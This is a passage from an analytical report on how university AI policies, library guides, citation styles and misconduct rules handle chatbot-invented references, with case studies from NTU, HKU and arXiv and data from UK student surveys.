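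Two of the researchers read five of the websites and drew up nine coding fields: authorship, acknowledgement, plagiarism, assessment design, detection of AI use, the person responsible, proper use, improper use and communication with students. The list did not include accuracy, but they could add fields when something didn't fit.

All 23 universities gave advice on academic integrity. About 60% covered plagiarism or misconduct, 57% covered acknowledging AI use, and 61% covered AI detectors. Nine universities discouraged using detectors, and five suggested trying them with caution. More universities gave advice on designing assessments (74%) and on how instructors can talk to students about AI (87%).

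These figures fit the view that plagiarism dominated, but the search method made this result likely. Besides phrases such as "ChatGPT policy", the researchers report searching for the related terms "academic integrity", "academic honesty" and "plagiarism". They also excluded guidance written for students, so they could not have counted a page warning students about invented references.

Moorhouse and colleagues write that many of the 23 universities' guidelines pointed out problems with inaccuracy, bias, privacy and copyright, but the paper gives no number.

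McDonald, Johri and colleagues (2024) did a larger study, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*. Between 9 October and 26 November 2023 they collected 141 documents from 116 American universities, all in the category with the most research activity. Four researchers developed the codes using documents from 30 of the universities. Two of them then tried the codes on ten more universities, agreed almost perfectly and divided up the rest.

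In the study, 73 universities (63%) encouraged instructors to use generative AI in teaching, 65 supplied syllabus wording and 44 gave a format for citing a chatbot. Again, there is no separate count of universities that addressed accuracy. "Bias and inaccuracy" is one of eight subjects under the heading "talk with students", which applied to 61 universities, and fact-checking comes under the heading for classroom activities, which applied to 58.

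The study can't show whether universities wrote more about plagiarism or factual error, because it has no total for either. Plagiarism has no total because "academic integrity and plagiarism" is another of the eight subjects to discuss with students.

The 44 citation formats are still informative, because writing one requires a university to decide what a student should record about a chatbot, which takes more thought than a general warning. McDonald and colleagues find it odd that under these formats students must cite their other sources individually but can credit everything in a chatbot's answer to ChatGPT. They take this to suggest that universities care about authenticity and not about whose work the chatbot drew on.

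### Library guides

Many library guides on generative AI mentioned errors, but more of them covered credit. By the end of February 2024, libraries at American research universities had published at least 102 guides, or sections of guides, on the subject. Academic integrity or citation came up in 78, misinformation or disinformation in 59, and hallucinations in 51. One would expect library guides to mention errors more often than advice from teaching centres does, because librarians had been looking for nonexistent articles since early 2023.

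Ru and Tang (2025), in *Promoting AI literacy through U.S. academic libraries*, got a different ranking a few months later. They started with 114 members of the Association of Research Libraries and 83 of the Oberlin Group, whose libraries mostly serve liberal arts colleges. Seventy of these libraries had written new guides on generative AI with explanatory text. They downloaded the guides in the last week of June 2024 and counted each library once, however many guides it had.

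They took their codes from an AI literacy framework by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, and added topics that librarians wrote about but the framework lacked. The additions included reviewing answers for fake citations and all the codes on disclosing AI use, which suggests that librarians had thought about both problems more than the framework's writers had.

The results that bear most directly on the three views are these:

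- 52 of the 70 libraries (74.3%) explained how to cite AI-generated content.
- 44 (62.9%) told readers to review it for hallucinations.
- 39 (55.7%) discussed academic integrity, and the same number covered disclosing AI use in classroom work.
- 36 (51.4%) told readers to review content for accuracy.
- One library (1.4%) covered checking for errors of reasoning.

The last figure matters because a chatbot's answer can contain accurate facts and still draw a bad conclusion from them. For example, an answer might correctly state that cities with more police have more crime, cite two real articles, and conclude that police cause crime. A student who looked up both articles would find nothing wrong with the references.

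In Ru and Tang's count, only five more libraries covered hallucinations than covered academic integrity. When the two tested their coding on seven guides, they agreed about 84% of the time, so another pair of coders might well have reversed the order. Citation's lead over both topics is more secure.

### Verification ahead of integrity

In July and August 2024, Ullah and colleagues looked for guidelines at the top 50 universities in the QS ranking and found them at 41. They scored each set against 24 yes-or-no items. They had based the items on earlier research, asked five academics to comment on them and tried them out on other universities.

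Seven of the items concern ethical and legal issues. The most common was evaluating and verifying a chatbot's output, which appeared in 38 of the 41 guidelines, followed by academic integrity and misconduct in 36 and data privacy and security in 35. Referencing and citing AI output appeared in only 23, and AI detectors in 17. The difference between the top two is small, and nearly all the guidelines covered both.

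By the summer of 2024, most leading universities that had published guidelines were telling people to check what a chatbot produced, though the advice was not always aimed at students. The page that Ullah and colleagues list for Cornell is on its IT department's website, and those for Oxford and Manchester are on communications pages. Universities have good reason to mention accuracy when advising staff who use a chatbot to write publicity, but students might never see that advice.

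The list also mistakenly gives the same University of Chicago web address for Chicago and Cambridge. If this is more than a copying error, the researchers scored Cambridge on Chicago's guidelines, but correcting one university's score would not change the overall pattern.

Some of the 41 guidelines did more than tell people to check a chatbot's output, but only eight explained how AI algorithms work. Ullah and colleagues consider this a serious gap, because readers who don't know how a chatbot produces text will find it hard to understand its limitations, including hallucinations. Thirteen guidelines (32%) covered recording a student's prompts, and the same number covered recording the chatbot's outputs. The article's discussion puts the share at "less than one-fifth", but its table of results gives 13 of 41.

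Researchers disagree about whether students should keep such records. Ardito, cited by Ullah and colleagues, argues that recording every exchange can be burdensome and unrealistic, and may deter students from using the tools fully. In medical research, by contrast, the recommended practice is to document every interaction, because the answer can change when a prompt is slightly altered or just repeated. A marker can use a record to see what the chatbot wrote and where an error came from, but needs another source to check whether the answer was right.

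*Assessing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools Usage Guidelines at the Top 200 Universities*, a follow-up posted in August 2026, applied the same 24 items to a larger group of 200 universities, 180 of which had public guidelines. More than 80% of the guidelines covered academic integrity, the limitations of AI tools, privacy, the use of AI in teaching and assessment, and the need to acknowledge AI use. Fewer than 40% covered how the algorithms work, how to report forbidden use, the recording of prompts or the adoption of outputs.

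The follow-up's abstract does not place verification in either group. Its coverage might therefore be between 40% and 80%, well below the earlier 93%, but an abstract need not list every common topic. A decline would also be hard to interpret, because most of the 200 universities were not in the earlier survey. The researchers report significant progress in overall coverage among the 50 universities they reassessed. The need to acknowledge AI has clearly become a standard part of these guidelines, while instructions on recording prompts are still uncommon.

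### Guidance for professional researchers

None of these counts focuses on research, and McDonald and colleagues found that university policies in 2023 rarely mentioned it. Fewer than ten of the 116 universities they studied mentioned research in connection with privacy, mostly to tell researchers to be careful with confidential data.

Separate guidance for researchers had appeared by summer 2024. Ganguly, Johri and colleagues searched for such guidance at 146 leading American research universities between 20 July and 27 August 2024 and found 30 sets that met their criteria (*Generative Artificial Intelligence for Academic Research*, 2025). Twenty-eight sets let researchers decide whether to use generative AI, and two disallowed it, largely because of the risks.

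The guidance covered how chatbots work in more detail than most guidelines from the top 50 universities. Universities told researchers to learn that a model predicts text, that its training data ends at a certain date, and that its output has other limitations. They also explained how to acknowledge and disclose AI use, and referred researchers to funders and publishers for current rules.

Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the guidance makes individual researchers responsible for compliance and accountable for any lapses. This resembles the complaint that universities left checking to students, but it is less troubling because professional researchers already answer for every claim in their papers and are trained to check them. The conclusion is only partly about factual error, since compliance also includes privacy, authorship and intellectual property.

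The selection again affects what the study can show. Ganguly and colleagues left out library material on research for student essays, and teaching material mainly about literature reviews or background reading. People are most likely to ask a chatbot for references when doing these tasks.

### How the coding changes the ranking

Suppose a university publishes this guideline: "Chatbots invent references, so check every one, and declare any use of a chatbot on your cover sheet." It gives about equal weight to error and credit. The researchers would probably have coded it as follows:

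- Moorhouse and colleagues would have put it under acknowledgement. They would have needed a new field for the warning.
- McDonald and colleagues might have recorded neither half. The guideline contains no citation format, and they counted inaccuracy mainly as something for instructors to discuss with students.
- Ru and Tang would have recorded both halves, under fake citations and disclosure.
- Ullah and colleagues would have ticked verification, and perhaps also referencing and citing.

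A thousand such guidelines could therefore make universities look preoccupied with plagiarism, or equally concerned about both problems.

Combining topics has a similar effect. The figure of 78 library guides out of 102 combines academic integrity with citation, so a guide that only showed how to format a ChatGPT reference counted toward it. False content had separate totals of 59 guides for misinformation and 51 for hallucinations. Some guides covered both, so the two totals can't be added. Between 59 and 102 guides mentioned at least one of them, so false content may have been less or more common than integrity and citation.

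One can also do the reverse with Ru and Tang's figures, in which 44 libraries covered hallucinations and 39 covered academic integrity. If citation and integrity counted as one topic, at least 52 libraries would have covered it, putting it ahead of hallucinations unless those were combined with accuracy too. Ru and Tang did calculate average rates for whole groups of codes, and reviewing AI-generated content (28%) and disclosing AI use (27.9%) were nearly tied.

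Some researchers give each document only one code. Mak, Clear and colleagues (2025) did this in *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI*, a review of 293 research papers on AI in computing education. They chose the code that seemed most important, such as "risks and reliability" or "honesty and deception", and used a general code for papers with several issues and no single focus. Coding university guidelines this way would leave those that dealt evenly with error and plagiarism out of both totals.

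Percentages also depend on the denominator. The 38 guidelines that covered verification are 93% of those Ullah and colleagues found, but they come from only 76% of the top 50 universities. The 44 libraries that warned about hallucinations are 63% of the 70 whose guides Ru and Tang coded, but 22% of the 197 they began with. The lower figures are probably too low, because some universities keep their guidelines on internal sites, and Ru and Tang excluded AI advice that some libraries had added to older guides.

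### Mentioned, required, taught

Under the third view, universities did warn about errors, so a count of warnings can't refute it. A better test would distinguish three things a university can do, each of which helps the student with two invented references differently.

| Step | Example of a guideline | What the student learns |
|---|---|---|
| Error is mentioned | "Chatbots sometimes make up references." | Some of the five works may not exist |
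| Checking is required | "You must verify every reference before you submit." | The student has to find out which ones |
| Checking is taught | "Look up the title, then read the article and compare it with your sentence." | How to find the two invented works and use the three real ones correctly |

Universities don't have to take these steps in order. A library can teach students how to check but leave it optional, and a conduct office can require checking without explaining how to do it.

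The evidence that policies mentioned inaccuracy is good for 2024 and weaker for 2023. "Many" of the instructor guidelines from June 2023 mentioned it, as did an unknown number of the 116 American universities that autumn. By mid-2024, 44 of 70 libraries and 38 of 41 leading universities mentioned it. Every policy obtained for the Danish study from early 2024 also contained a warning. Luo classed reliability as a miscellaneous problem in policies from November 2023, which shows that a topic can be present without being prominent.

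The figure of 38 is the closest thing to a count of requirements, but it is an upper limit, because Ullah and colleagues included guidelines that mentioned the need to evaluate and verify AI output. A warning that answers may be wrong would probably have counted, as would a statement that students must check every reference. Even "must" may have little force. Moorhouse and colleagues define guidelines as non-mandatory recommendations and think that most of the documents they coded fit this definition, including those that universities called policies. Researchers who use AI face something closer to a requirement, since they are accountable for lapses, but Ganguly and colleagues reached that conclusion about compliance in general, not about checking references.

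Ru and Tang coded library guides separately for reviewing content for fake citations and for strategies for reviewing content. Each topic must have appeared at between seven and 34 of the 70 libraries, because neither is among the topics that at least half covered or those that fewer than 10% covered. Some of the strategies were general methods such as SIFT. Only two libraries presented their guides as modules resembling an online course, with activities or reflection exercises.

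In this sample, 44 libraries warned about hallucinations, at most 34 offered strategies, and two offered something like a lesson. The third view predicts this pattern. The counts do not fully confirm that universities seldom taught checking, because 34 libraries would be nearly half the sample, and a short written explanation can be enough for a student who wants to look up a title.

Teaching centres also suggested early on that instructors have students practise checking chatbot output. In June 2023, ten of the universities that Moorhouse and colleagues studied suggested building chatbots into assessments, mostly by having students generate an answer and criticise it. That autumn, the University of Chicago suggested creating text for students to fact-check, as practice in the research skills of their discipline. Yale suggested having students analyse a chatbot's statements for inaccurate,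 misleading or incomplete information. McDonald and colleagues quote both suggestions, among other examples. Nobody counted how many instructors used the advice.

McDonald and colleagues are sceptical of such lessons. They found that the guidance cited no research showing that the activities work, and they worry that students will spend their time prompting and criticising a chatbot instead of examining their own ideas. They argue that students should fact-check and compare their own work anyway. This is a reasonable objection to courses organised around ChatGPT, but it has less force against a single class in which students trace five references, since they can use that skill on any source.

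### What a count of mentions cannot show

A count scores one sentence at the bottom of a web page the same as a worked example with screenshots. None of these studies reports separately how many universities told students to confirm that a real source supports the sentence citing it. A university that asked students only to check that a title exists could therefore score the same for verification as one that asked them to read every article.

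A missing topic is also hard to interpret, because the university may cover it elsewhere. The page that Ullah and colleagues list for University College London is from a library guide on acknowledging AI. The next page of that guide might have warned about false answers, but a count based strictly on the listed page would have missed it. Counts can also overstate what a student reads when researchers combine everything a university or library has published, as Ru and Tang did. A library is then counted as covering both citation and hallucinations, even if the two topics are in separate guides and a student reads only the one on citation.

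The results for top universities may not hold elsewhere. Ru and Tang found that members of the Association of Research Libraries covered significantly more of the AI literacy framework than Oberlin Group libraries, possibly because of differences in resources, priorities and training. Most of these counts cover highly ranked or research-intensive universities, which can afford staff to write AI guides. The percentages leave out students at small colleges that have no guide.

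The counts can't show whether policies warned about error from the start. The earliest count dates from June 2023, several months after the first bans. As in Denmark, the original wording can be hard to recover, and 15 of the 23 guidelines in that count had no date of issue. By August 2024, 19 of the 41 guidelines that Ullah and colleagues examined still had no release or update date.

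## Whether citation and misconduct rules catch invented references

Of the 70 libraries in Ru and Tang's count, 52 explained how to cite a chatbot and 44 told readers to look for hallucinations. The gap matters more because citing a chatbot does not expose its errors, although the main style guides do tell writers to check for them. Misconduct rules catch some invented references, but often because a panel takes them as a sign of undeclared AI use. A student who has declared the chatbot may not be guilty of that offence.

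### What the style guides ask for

The Modern Language Association (MLA) and the American Psychological Association (APA) publish two of the best-known citation styles. MLA issued its advice on chatbots in March 2023, and APA published an official format less than a month later.

The University of Arkansas lists three MLA recommendations for its students. Writers should cite a chatbot whenever they quote, paraphrase or use its content, acknowledge other uses such as editing or translation, and "take care to vet the secondary sources it cites". An MLA reference to a chatbot has no author. It gives the prompt in place of a title, followed by the tool, its version, the company, the date and a link.

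MLA's advice on vetting sources is fairly precise. According to Oklahoma State University's *AI in Academic Research and Writing*, writers who can open a source and confirm that it contains the information and that the information is correct should consider citing that source, since the chatbot only helped them find it. This covers both checks that a reference needs. The student with five references would have had to drop two and read the other three.

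Readers cannot retrieve someone else's chat, which made it difficult for APA to decide how to cite one. Writers normally cite unretrievable material, such as a private email, as a personal communication, but a chatbot is not a person. McAdoo (2023), in *How to cite ChatGPT*, therefore treated the answer as the output of software. A reference names OpenAI as the author and ChatGPT as the title, with the version and a link to the tool. Because ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently each time, McAdoo also asked writers to give the prompt and suggested putting long answers in an appendix.

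McAdoo asked ChatGPT whether the divide between left-brained and right-brained people was real, then asked for sources. ChatGPT gave five references. Four led to real works, but the fifth had a DOI that belonged to a different article, and McAdoo could find no work that matched its listed authors, date and title. McAdoo advised authors to consider routinely checking references this way, and added that it may be better to read and cite the original works than to rely on the chatbot's interpretation.

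The post that set out APA's official format included a warning about invented references, with an example. The warning came near the end, under "Other questions about citing ChatGPT", so a student who wanted only the format could easily have missed it.

Both organisations have since revised their advice. MLA revised its advice on 13 August 2025, according to *Generative AI References in MLA Style* (2026), a handout from Texas Christian University. A repost of MLA's announcement, *How do I cite generative AI in MLA style?* (2026), lists the changes. MLA now prefers a stable link to the conversation itself, wants the model's name in the reference, and gives more guidance on sources a chatbot has used.

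Since 9 September 2025, APA has allowed writers to cite a particular chat, with its date, title and link, whenever this would help readers, and to cite the tool in general when sharing the chat would be unhelpful or unethical. Oklahoma State University gives these formats and also advises always verifying AI content against reliable sources.

APA does not expect a citation for common software, even if it has AI built in. Royal Roads University, in British Columbia, gives Copilot within Microsoft Word as an example. A student could presumably get a reference from Copilot while typing an essay and conclude that there was nothing to cite. The university still tells students to verify any information that came from AI, so the student would have to check the reference even if Copilot did not need a citation.

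### What a citation to a chatbot is good for

A citation normally shows where a writer got material and helps the reader check it. Citing a chatbot can show the source quite well, since a marker can see which parts of an essay came from ChatGPT and, with a shared link, read the whole exchange. But a reader who opens the chat to check a claim will find only the same claim, including any reference the chatbot invented.

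The link in a chatbot citation may not lead to the chat. TCU's example citation, about the ruined statue in Shelley's "Ozymandias", has a date in January 2026 but ends with ChatGPT's general web address, so a reader who follows it reaches the chatbot and not the answer. MLA accepts the general address only if the tool has no stable link to the conversation.

People who want students to cite chatbots can reply that they meant the citation as a warning to readers, not as evidence, and that without it a chatbot's sentence would look like the student's own. The American debate association described earlier told debaters not to cite chatbots at all, because it wants sources that an opponent can examine. A student could satisfy both sides by declaring the chatbot as a tool and citing something else for the facts, which is close to MLA's advice on vetting.

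Blechinger (2026) raises a deeper objection in *Probabilistic Obliteration and Formulaic Fabrication*. Blechinger, at the University of Calgary, taught workshops on citing AI and became uneasy about presenting the templates as if they had solved the problem. The article starts from the sociologist Robert Merton's distinction between a reference's instrumental function, which is to lead readers to a work they may not know, and its symbolic function, which is to credit the work's author.

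On this view, APA's template fails at the symbolic function because it credits OpenAI with text that derives from many human writers. Blechinger discusses an alternative from the writing instructor Anna Mills, which names the author as "Unknown human authors statistically remixed by ChatGPT". Blechinger likes that it acknowledges those writers but admits that it is useless for finding anything.

An invented reference can't lead readers to a source, because the source doesn't exist. It can still give credit of a sort if the chatbot attaches a real scholar's name to it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) found that this credit goes disproportionately to men and to scholars who are already prominent. The study audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025.

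Blechinger also blames the way universities teach citation. Students learn mainly that they must cite to avoid plagiarism and must get the format right, often while software checks their work for copying. References then become a form of protection for the student, and an invented one protects as well as a real one until somebody looks it up. If Blechinger is right, years of warnings about plagiarism helped to make invented references acceptable to students. The argument is plausible, but it rests on theory and Blechinger's teaching experience, not on evidence of what students think a bibliography is for. Blechinger also criticizes the style guides more harshly than they deserve, given their advice on checking.

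### Librarians who asked ChatGPT how to cite ChatGPT

Advice on checking helps only if it reaches students, and most students probably learn citation rules from a library page. Moulaison-Sandy's *What is a person?* (2023) tracked these pages in the weeks around APA's announcement. Lewis summarises the study in *Academic Libraries' Citation Guides to ChatGPT Show Mixed Levels of Accuracy*.

Once a week for six weeks, Moulaison-Sandy searched Google for American university pages on citing ChatGPT in APA style and coded the library pages in the first three pages of results. APA had at first suggested citing ChatGPT as a web page or a personal communication. It dropped this advice before the study began, but 40% to 60% of the library pages still gave it. Between 13% and 40% reproduced ChatGPT's own answer on how to cite it.

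A week after APA published its official format, Moulaison-Sandy looked at the nine library pages that Google ranked highest. None was fully up to date. Three linked to APA's post, five contained outdated advice, and three still gave ChatGPT's answer.

Two weeks gave libraries little time to update their pages, and Google may have ranked old pages above better ones. The pages that quoted ChatGPT are more worrying, because those librarians had asked a chatbot a factual question and passed the answer on to students in the same months that other librarians were warning against this. A student who followed such a page might have credited ChatGPT incorrectly, and one who used only the format would not have learned about McAdoo's fifth reference.

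Some current citation pages cover both acknowledging AI use and checking for invented sources. *AI platforms*, from Massey University in New Zealand, tells students above its APA examples to acknowledge permitted AI use in a statement. It also warns that AI can create sources that do not exist and tells students to check all the sources it generates.

### One course, three treatments

When a student submits an invented reference, a university can lower the mark for poor scholarship, take the reference as evidence of undeclared AI use, or treat it as fabrication. A dispute at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore involved all three.

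In April 2025, NTU began investigating three students over non-existent citations in an assignment. All three received zero for using generative AI where the course prohibited it (NTU, 2025). Rice Media's *The NTU Saga Reveals a Troubling Lack of Clarity* gives the students' account under pseudonyms. They said they had used AI to sort their references and admitted to broken links and typos, but denied citing works that did not exist.

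One of them, "Adam", had used ChatGPT to organise a bibliography and to summarise and find information in papers, and said he then read the originals. He said that the professor first took off ten marks for mistakes in the bibliography, and that the university later replaced this penalty with a zero. A second student persuaded a panel in June that her actions were not an abuse of AI, and was told that the "academic fraud" label would be removed from her record.

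In July an appeal panel upheld one student's zero. According to NTU (2025), the panel found 14 instances of false citations or data in her essay and said they were not mere typographical errors. It called citing non-existent sources a "serious form of academic misconduct" because research depends on accurate citation. NTU added that such errors are commonly linked to generative AI.

Under the panel's reasoning, a false source is an offence regardless of who or what produced it. But the course had also banned AI, so the case does not show whether the false citations alone would have earned a zero.

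### Poor scholarship: no need to prove intent

A marker only has to show that the references are wrong to take ten marks off an essay, whether the student used a chatbot, miscopied a title or invented the work on purpose. Southampton's current rule of this kind treats limited slips as "poor academic practice", which can lead to extra training without a penalty. The University of Bath's earlier guidance put failure to fact-check a chatbot in a similar category.

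This treatment suits honest mistakes, and students can learn from it. But the penalty may be very small. If the bibliography is worth a tenth of the marks, a student in a hurry could reasonably decide to risk an invented reference, especially if markers rarely check.

### Evidence of AI use: an inference that can be wrong

A panel that treats an invented reference as evidence has to infer from it what the student did. Stanford Law School's rule includes such an inference, a presumption that the student used AI if a cited source does not exist.

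The British case mentioned earlier, in which a postgraduate blamed careless record-keeping, shows how the inference can go wrong. According to the OIA summary, Turnitin had flagged a high proportion of the essay as AI-generated, and the student supplied earlier versions and the correct sources. The university still failed the student for the whole module and capped any resit marks. The complaint was settled, so the case does not establish whether the student had used AI.

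In a hypothetical class of 200 students, 40 use a chatbot for an essay without declaring it. Ten of those 40 essays cite a work that doesn't exist, and so do four of the other 160, because the student garbled a real reference. A panel that infers undeclared chatbot use from the reference alone will be right in ten of the 14 cases, or about 71%. That meets the balance of probability standard, which requires only that something is more likely than not, but the panel will also find four honest students guilty of misconduct.

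The number of false references helps to separate these cases, since a student can garble one reference more easily than 14. Their form helps less, because an invented reference can look much like one a student copied badly. Blechinger reports a study by Watson of 46 suspected fabrications that instructors and students at the University of Mississippi found in spring 2023. Two were false in every part, and the other 44 mixed real and false elements, such as a real author with an invented title.

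Under the OIA's casework note, universities should look beyond the reference. They should tell students in writing what they may have done wrong and share the evidence. Asking for notes and drafts can help, and universities may also hold an oral examination on the content of the work. If they find misconduct, they should explain why a lesser penalty would not be enough. These safeguards help establish how the student produced the essay, but they do not correct the false reference, which remains in the bibliography even if the panel clears the student.

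Using errors as evidence can also discourage students from disclosing chatbot use. The NTU student "Cassie" told Rice Media that she was in trouble because she had told the professor about ChatGPT. She doubted that staff could otherwise have distinguished its mistakes from ordinary typos. Students who reach the same conclusion will stop declaring chatbot use, and markers will have to rely even more on clues such as invented references.

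### Fabrication: what did the student know?

If an invented reference counts as fabrication, a panel has to decide what the student knew or should have known, but not whether AI was involved. Universities word this knowledge requirement very differently.

Adelphi's definition of fabrication requires intent, so a student who believed that all five works existed has not fabricated anything. Declaring the use of a chatbot would help this defence, because someone who meant to deceive the marker would be unlikely to point out where the references came from.

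A rule that covers negligence applies when a student fails to take reasonable care. The University of Bath's 2023 page, last updated in September 2024, confusingly combined this standard with intent. Fabrication covered the "negligent, false or misleading representation" of evidence, but only "with the intention to deceive the marker". A negligent student doesn't intend to deceive anyone, so it is hard to see when the word "negligent" could have applied. Under Bath's 2026 guidance, negligent misrepresentation counts as fabrication.

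Carelessness with references is older than chatbots. Basaraba (2026), in *Moving Citational Justice from the Print Age into the Artificial Intelligence Age*, describes "neglectful citation", which means copying references from a source such as Wikipedia or a chatbot without checking them. The student in the opening case did this. Copying a reference from a published article without reading the cited work was less risky than copying one from a chatbot, though, because the work usually existed.

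A negligence standard also makes the library warnings relevant to whether a student is at fault. A student who has never heard that chatbots invent references can argue that the mistake was reasonable, but that argument is much harder to make if the assignment brief clearly warned about it.

Nobody can easily count how often universities choose each treatment. The University of East Anglia, responding to a freedom of information request about AI misconduct, said it had no separate category for such cases. Its reply, *FOI_25-148 Academic misconduct and misuse of artificial intelligence*, identified 453 formal investigations for suspected plagiarism and collusion in 2023–24 that might be relevant, and estimated that reading the files would take 75.5 hours. Any invented references in those files are therefore recorded as plagiarism or collusion cases.

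### Theses and published research

Definitions of research misconduct usually include fabrication and falsification as well as plagiarism. The US federal rules for publicly funded health research include all three, but they define fabrication as making up data or results, and an invented reference is not obviously either. The case for calling it fabrication is strongest in a literature review, where the works the researcher found are the results. The rules also require that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and they exclude honest error. A doctoral student who knows that chatbots invent references and copies a list without checking it might have difficulty showing that this was an honest error.

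Research policies on AI often address credit. Under NTU's policy for researchers, failing to acknowledge generative AI could be plagiarism, and therefore research misconduct, especially if the AI produced ideas or helped with a literature review. Thesis writers declare their use of AI in the statement of originality. The policy also rules out naming a chatbot as an author, because a chatbot cannot take responsibility for a paper's accuracy.

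According to McMaster University's summary, APA's journals require authors who draft with AI to disclose this in the methods section, cite the tool and upload its full output. An editor could compare that output with the paper to see where an invented reference came from, but would still have to search for the cited work to discover that it was invented.

The University of Hong Kong (HKU) had to decide such a case in 2025. On 17 October the journal *China Population and Development Studies* published a paper by a doctoral student and Paul Yip, a professor of social work, on 40 years of falling fertility in Hong Kong. At least 20 of its 61 references appeared not to exist, according to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025). The allegations first appeared on social media.

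Yip apologised on behalf of both authors. According to Engineering Review, he said that the student, who was the lead author, had used AI to help with the references and had not verified them. Yip said he learned of the problem only after the allegations appeared online.

HKU confirmed on 17 December that the paper cited non-existent publications generated by AI, and that the student had not disclosed this. RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025) reports that Yip, the corresponding author, stepped down as associate dean and left the research committees of the faculty and the university. The journal retracted the paper at his request, and the student became subject to disciplinary procedures. HKU also promised to strengthen its compulsory training and assessment for researchers, including on AI.

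In February 2023 HKU treated using ChatGPT without permission as potential plagiarism and did not mention false answers. By the end of 2025 it was disciplining people over references that did not exist. In its statement, HKU still linked the false references to the failure to disclose AI, and did not say how serious either would have been alone. Yip's case is clearer on this point because, by his account, he neither used the AI nor knew about it. He seems to have lost his posts for failing to catch someone else's error.

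Springer Nature also accepted some blame, acknowledging in the retraction note that the editorial office had overlooked checking the references, according to VnExpress' *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found*. (The headline is misleading, since Yip resigned as associate dean, not as professor.) Rules for students almost never make the person who receives the work share responsibility for checking its references.

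### Penalties for not checking

arXiv's one-year ban, announced in May 2026, avoids the question of intent. In the announcement, which 404 Media quotes, the test is whether a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a language model had produced. A hallucinated reference can be such evidence, and so can a leftover remark from the chatbot, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. The reason given is that nothing else in the paper can then be trusted.

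That inference is stronger than inferring from a false reference that a student used AI without declaring it. An author who had looked for the cited work would have found that it did not exist, so the reference shows a failure to check, whether or not the author meant to deceive anyone. A moderator with a long queue has little reason to give the paper more time, even though its experiments may be sound.

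arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, provided that they agreed to be listed. Steinn Sigurðsson, its scientific director, told CERN Courier that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. In a number of cases arXiv will then accept only work that has passed peer review elsewhere, typically until the author has submitted three such papers. For a collaboration of thousands, it would leave the collaboration to identify and punish the member responsible.

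Journals mostly respond to invented references by retracting the paper. Retraction Watch reported that a BMJ Group journal had retracted an article with fabricated references by a high-school student, although the notice also cited evidence of manipulated peer review. The same report gives an estimate that one in 277 papers indexed in PubMed, the main database of medical research, has fabricated references. Yin found that preprint servers and journals catch only a fraction of fabricated references. An author who submits one is therefore unlikely to be penalized, even under a severe rule.

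### The five references, rule by rule

The student in the opening case declared that a chatbot had supplied the references and did not know that two were invented. The decisions below assume the student is telling the truth.

| Rule | Likely decision | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| APA and MLA advice | The student should have checked all five works, but there is no penalty | Style guides can't discipline anyone |
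| Plagiarism | No offence | The student credited the chatbot |
| Poor academic practice (Southampton) | A lower mark or extra training | Whether the slip was limited |
| Unauthorised AI use (Stanford Law School) | A breach | Whether the student had written permission beforehand |
| Fabrication with intent (Adelphi) | No offence | Whether the panel believes the student |
| Fabrication including negligence (Bath, 2026) | Misconduct | Whether a careful student would have checked |
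| arXiv's ban | A year's suspension, if the work were a preprint | Whether the reference proves that nobody checked |

If the student had hidden their use of the chatbot, the panel at Adelphi would have had more reason to suspect intent, and Stanford Law School would have presumed AI use from the two missing works. Bath and arXiv would probably have made the same decisions.

The three real references could still be cited for claims they do not support, a problem that Tay points out remains even when a search tool has retrieved real works. If one of the articles found the opposite of what the essay reports, arXiv would have difficulty calling that incontrovertible evidence of unchecked AI output, because people also misread articles without using AI. A panel at Bath could perhaps treat the error as negligent misrepresentation, but only if a marker had opened the article. The student would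 have caught the mistake before submission by following MLA's advice.

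## What students report about rules, errors and checking

In surveys, most students know that chatbots make errors, but fewer than half say they usually check for them, and most say their university has given them no AI training. Under a rule that covers negligence, students have a better excuse for submitting an invented reference if they didn't know that chatbots produce them, but the surveys suggest that few can still say this.

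Awareness, reported checking and actual checking are easy to confuse. A student given five references by a chatbot could know that chatbots invent some, tell a pollster that they usually check, and still copy all five into the bibliography without checking them. Surveys can measure what students know and what they say they do, but finding out what they actually do requires watching them work.

### Accusations and false results

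The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, has published an annual survey of UK undergraduates about AI since 2024. Kortext, a company that sells AI study tools, has sponsored all three surveys. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports the answers that 1,054 full-time undergraduates gave in December 2025, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

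In the two latest surveys, HEPI asked what makes students less likely to use AI for their studies. Students could choose several reasons, of which these are the main ones:

| Reason | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Being accused of cheating | 53% | 42% |
| Getting false results | 51% | 35% |
| Getting biased results | 37% | 32% |
| The university discourages or bans AI | 31% | 21% |
| The environmental impact | 15% | 23% |

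Fear of accusation and worry about false results were almost equally common in the *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025), with a difference well within the margin of error. More women chose accusation (59%) than false results (53%), while slightly more men chose false results (48%) than accusation (45%).

About half of the students saw false results as a reason to avoid AI, which suggests they had heard about more than plagiarism. But these figures don't show that universities had warned them, since a student can learn that a chatbot makes things up by using one.

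A year later both worries had fallen a lot, which is the safest conclusion to draw. The worry about being accused was now 7 points ahead, too large a lead to put down to sampling error. It is less certain that the lead really grew from 2 points, because a rough calculation puts the margin of error on that change at five or six points.

### Why the worries may have fallen

Chatbots may have become more accurate. That would explain why fewer students worry about false results, but not why fewer fear an accusation.

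Universities may also have made it clearer that students can use AI. Fewer students said that bans or discouragement put them off, and the share who felt encouraged to use AI rose from 28% to 36%. Permission gives students less reason to fear an accusation, but it doesn't make a chatbot's answers more reliable, so it doesn't obviously explain the larger fall in worry about false results.

Habit could explain both changes. Nearly nine in ten students were using AI for assessed work in the 2025 survey, and people tend to stop worrying about a risk they take every week without consequences. However, students' concern about the environment grew.

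The questionnaire may have contributed too. In 2026 HEPI added three reasons to the list: that the benefits of AI have been oversold, that it is hard to access, and that the student dislikes new educational technologies. The published percentages add up to about 2.9 reasons per student in 2025 and 2.8 in 2026. If students tick only two or three boxes, the new reasons will have taken some answers from the old ones. This seems unlikely to explain all of the 16-point fall.

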